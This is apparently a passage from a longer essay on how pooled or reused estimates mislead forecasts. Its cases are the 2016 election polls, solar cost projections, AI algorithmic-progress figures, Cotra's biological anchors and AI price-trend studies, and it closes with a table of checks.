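Before the 2016 US presidential election, several forecasters combined much the same public polls. All of them favored Hillary Clinton, but they gave Donald Trump very different chances of winning: about 29% at FiveThirtyEight, 15% at the *New York Times*, 2% at the *Huffington Post* and 1% or less at the Princeton Election Consortium. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, each by less than one percentage point.

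A major difference between the models was how strongly errors in different states were correlated. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points in each of three states, and the error in each lead has a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance of losing any one state is 16%. With these same polling averages, the chance of losing all three is 0.4% if the errors are independent, 3.4% if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 16% if they are identical.

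The American Association for Public Opinion Research later found reasons why the polls shared errors. Many state polls included too many college graduates and did not correct for this, and voters who decided late favored Trump in several decisive states. Averaging in more polls with the same flaw would have reduced the sampling error but not the bias.

Averaging the polls was reasonable, but the most confident forecasts allowed too little for an error shared by many states. Although one election can't show that FiveThirtyEight's 29% was the right probability, the result was about 15 times as likely under its forecast as under the *Huffington Post*'s.

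### Thousands of solar projections

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year compounds to 23%, and a fall of 15% a year compounds to 80%.

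Every projection was too low, so no weighted average of them could have been right. A large number of projections can also make the average look precise. If their errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error of the mean would be only 0.04 points, whereas the actual error was more than 12 points.

The projections were not independent, since many came from different runs of the same models. Modelers also made similar assumptions, such as a cost below which solar power could not fall. The error was already in the models, but pooling would have made it harder to notice by producing a precise mean that didn't show these assumptions.

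Past data would have exposed the forecasting error. Solar panel prices had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, much faster than even the most optimistic projection for complete solar systems. The two rates need not match, because panels are only part of a system's cost, but a gap that large needed an explanation.

### Three AI figures that seem to agree

In February 2026, Byrnes described a similar risk for AI in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He took three published figures: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for training compute, a guess of about 4× a year (a halving time of 6 months) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 3× a year (7½ months) that Gundlach and colleagues found for running open models. The halving times are close, so the figures seem to confirm one another.

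A standard meta-analysis would make the three figures seem to agree even more closely. If each log rate had a standard error of 0.3, the pooled mean would be 3.2× a year, with an interval from 2.3× to 4.5× and an I² of zero. But Byrnes argues that the three figures have different explanations.

He attributes most of the first to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the later correction to the balance between model size and training data, the two changes whose savings grow with scale.

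He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger group is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count this as a 1.5× improvement in software, but an outside analyst would see only more computing power. Multiplying Amodei's software gain by the analyst's growth in computing power would exaggerate total progress.

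Byrnes thinks the third figure, for inference, is right but mostly reflects distillation, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to run without making the original large model cheaper to train.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method have made training less than 10× as efficient since 2018, or about 1.3× a year, excluding the transformer and its correct tuning. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He suggests this could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from engineering optimizations and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year.

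That breakdown is plausible but not measured, and Byrnes says he is not an expert and wrote the post quickly. After comments from readers, he roughly doubled or tripled his estimate for the core learning method. His criticism of Amodei also assumes that a rate given for "today" applied for most of the previous seven years, but Amodei had cited a slower rate of 1.68× a year from 2020 and said progress had probably sped up.

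Regardless of those details, inference and training efficiency are different estimands, so similar values for them can't confirm each other. But Byrnes does not identify a forecast that pooled the three figures and failed, so this is a warning about a possible mistake.

### How 3× became a standard input

A single estimate can also gain authority through repetition. In 2023, before its main study of language models, Epoch AI published an interactive forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Its estimate of software progress came from image recognition and was 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.8× to 6×. The forecast used an internal poll to adjust this rate for possible differences between image recognition and more general AI.

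The 3× annual gain that Ho and colleagues found for language models in 2024 then became a common input to models of whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress. Epoch AI explains that these models depend on the return to research, $r$. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$, and progress accelerates on its own if $r$ is above 1.

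In the simplest version of such a model, analysts estimate $r$ by dividing the log rate of software progress by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's 2026 review calls 3× a year too conservative and gives its author's personal best guess of about 10×. Switching from 3× to 10× multiplies $r$ by 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1, so any earlier estimate between 0.48 and 1 would rise above the threshold of 1.

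The uncertainty in the 2024 estimate has a much larger effect. The researchers' 95% interval, recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64× a year, so the log rates at its ends, and the implied values of $r$, differ tenfold. A model that uses 3× as a fixed number leaves out most of this uncertainty. If several models use 3×, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share an input.

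Correcting the rate upward may not make the models more accurate. According to the review, the models credit research effort with gains that partly came from training larger AI models, which makes $r$ too high. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 report card in which John Crox judged earlier forecasts by comparing their assumptions with Epoch AI's figures, including 3.0× a year for software.

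### Biological anchors

This comparison made some forecasts look too slow, including the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, based partly on the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected when developers would have that much "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency.

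For software, her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. She also considered an older survey of six fields, with halving times from 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate, about 1.3× a year, because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that did not yet exist.

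Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions implied effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, compared with 10.7× in Epoch AI's figures. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Raising only the rate of software progress, from 1.3× to 3× a year, reduces the 22 years to 13, so this input accounts for most of the difference.

This error came from relying on a low estimate, not from pooling. Averaging Cotra's sources would not have corrected it, since even the shortest halving time she cited, 13 months, implies a gain of only 1.9× a year. Her reason for choosing a lower estimate was sensible at the time, and she acknowledged that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model.

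A wide distribution for software progress would have helped Cotra's forecast more than a better average. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, criticized the model as overconfident because it treated important inputs as fixed values. Cotra let readers change the assumptions, but the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically predicted today.

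Her forecast cannot be conclusively judged yet, because the event she forecast has not happened. Critics are comparing it with later forecasts, using an uncertain software rate. Still, the experiments that Gundlach led on transformers and LSTMs imply a software rate of slightly more than 2× a year at the scale of notable models in 2023, which is lower than most estimates but well above 1.3×.

### Checking the 2025 price trends

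Price trends allow a more direct check because later data are available. In March 2025, Epoch AI reported price declines ranging from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×, or 200× using only data from 2024 onward. It warned that the fastest declines might not last.

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported an average decline of 13× a year. At that rate, costs fall about 47-fold over 18 months, compared with 350-fold at the 2025 median of 50× a year and 2,800-fold at the higher figure of 200×. A company that had budgeted with the 2025 median could therefore have expected costs about seven times too low, and with the higher figure about 60 times too low.

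The warning seems to have been right, since Roodman and Bye's average decline is 75× a year even for newly reached scores, whose prices fall fastest. At 900× a year, the fitted price of GPT-4o's science score would have fallen from 21 cents per million tokens in December 2024 to about a fiftieth of a cent a year later.

But much of the gap between 50× and 13× may come from how recently each score was first reached. Each of the 21 series in the 2025 study began when a model set a new record, and half of them lasted 16 months or less. In Roodman and Bye's data, the rate slows from 75× a year at first to 4.7× a year after two years. If the log rate falls in a straight line between those points, the average over a score's first 16 months is about 30× a year, which would account for about 60% of the gap on a log scale.

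Other differences limit the comparison further:

- **Unit of cost.** The 2025 study tracked prices per token and excluded reasoning models, while the 2026 study tracked the cost of whole answers. Epoch AI checked six trends in 2025 and found that the two measures usually gave similar results. The largest difference was 400× per token against 200× for the whole evaluation.
- **Benchmarks.** The 2025 study included general knowledge, coding and user preference. The 2026 study covered mathematics, science and games.
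- **Period.** The main data for the 2026 study cover about three years, and nearly half of that time is before the 2025 study ended. The 13× is therefore not a clean test on new data.

The overlap between the studies' periods makes a simple slowdown hard to believe. If costs on the later study's measure had fallen 50× a year until February 2025, they could have fallen only about 4× a year afterwards, because the three-year average was 13×. Yet the cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in the 18 months after January 2025. This favorable example suggests that the studies differ in what they measure as well as in the periods they cover.

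Other estimates don't settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues found 5× to 10× a year and cite another team's results of 24.5× and 3.2× on two mathematics benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates about 73× a year for the cost of running evaluations on one broad index. A fair conclusion is that 50× was too high as a general forecast, but that the later data do not refute it as a description of young scores in 2023 and 2024.

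### Which check would have helped

Each case had a weakness that an analyst could have looked for before knowing the outcome.

| Case | Main weakness | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | Probable bias in small trials | Prediction interval and a test for small-study bias |
| 2016 election | Too little shared error between states | Repeat the forecast with more strongly correlated errors |
| Solar costs | Assumptions shared by many models | Compare projected rates with past declines |
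| Byrnes's three figures | Different estimands | Define what each figure measures before comparing values |
| The 3× input | One estimate reused without its interval | Trace the source and rerun the model at both ends of the interval |
| Biological anchors | A low rate treated as fixed | Use a distribution that includes much faster progress |
| 2025 price trends | Short series for newly reached scores | Group trends by age and leave out one model at a time |

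Some of these checks would have given only a partial warning. The prediction interval for magnesium would have included the possibility of no benefit, but its center would still have been wrong. Comparing solar projections with past cost declines would have shown that the projections were too cautious, but not that costs were about to fall even faster than before.

People also remember these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases can't show how often pooling misleads. Medicine has systematic comparisons that include the successes, but AI has nothing similar, and few AI forecasts have documented outcomes. Of the AI cases here, only the price trends have later measurements, and even those measure something slightly different.
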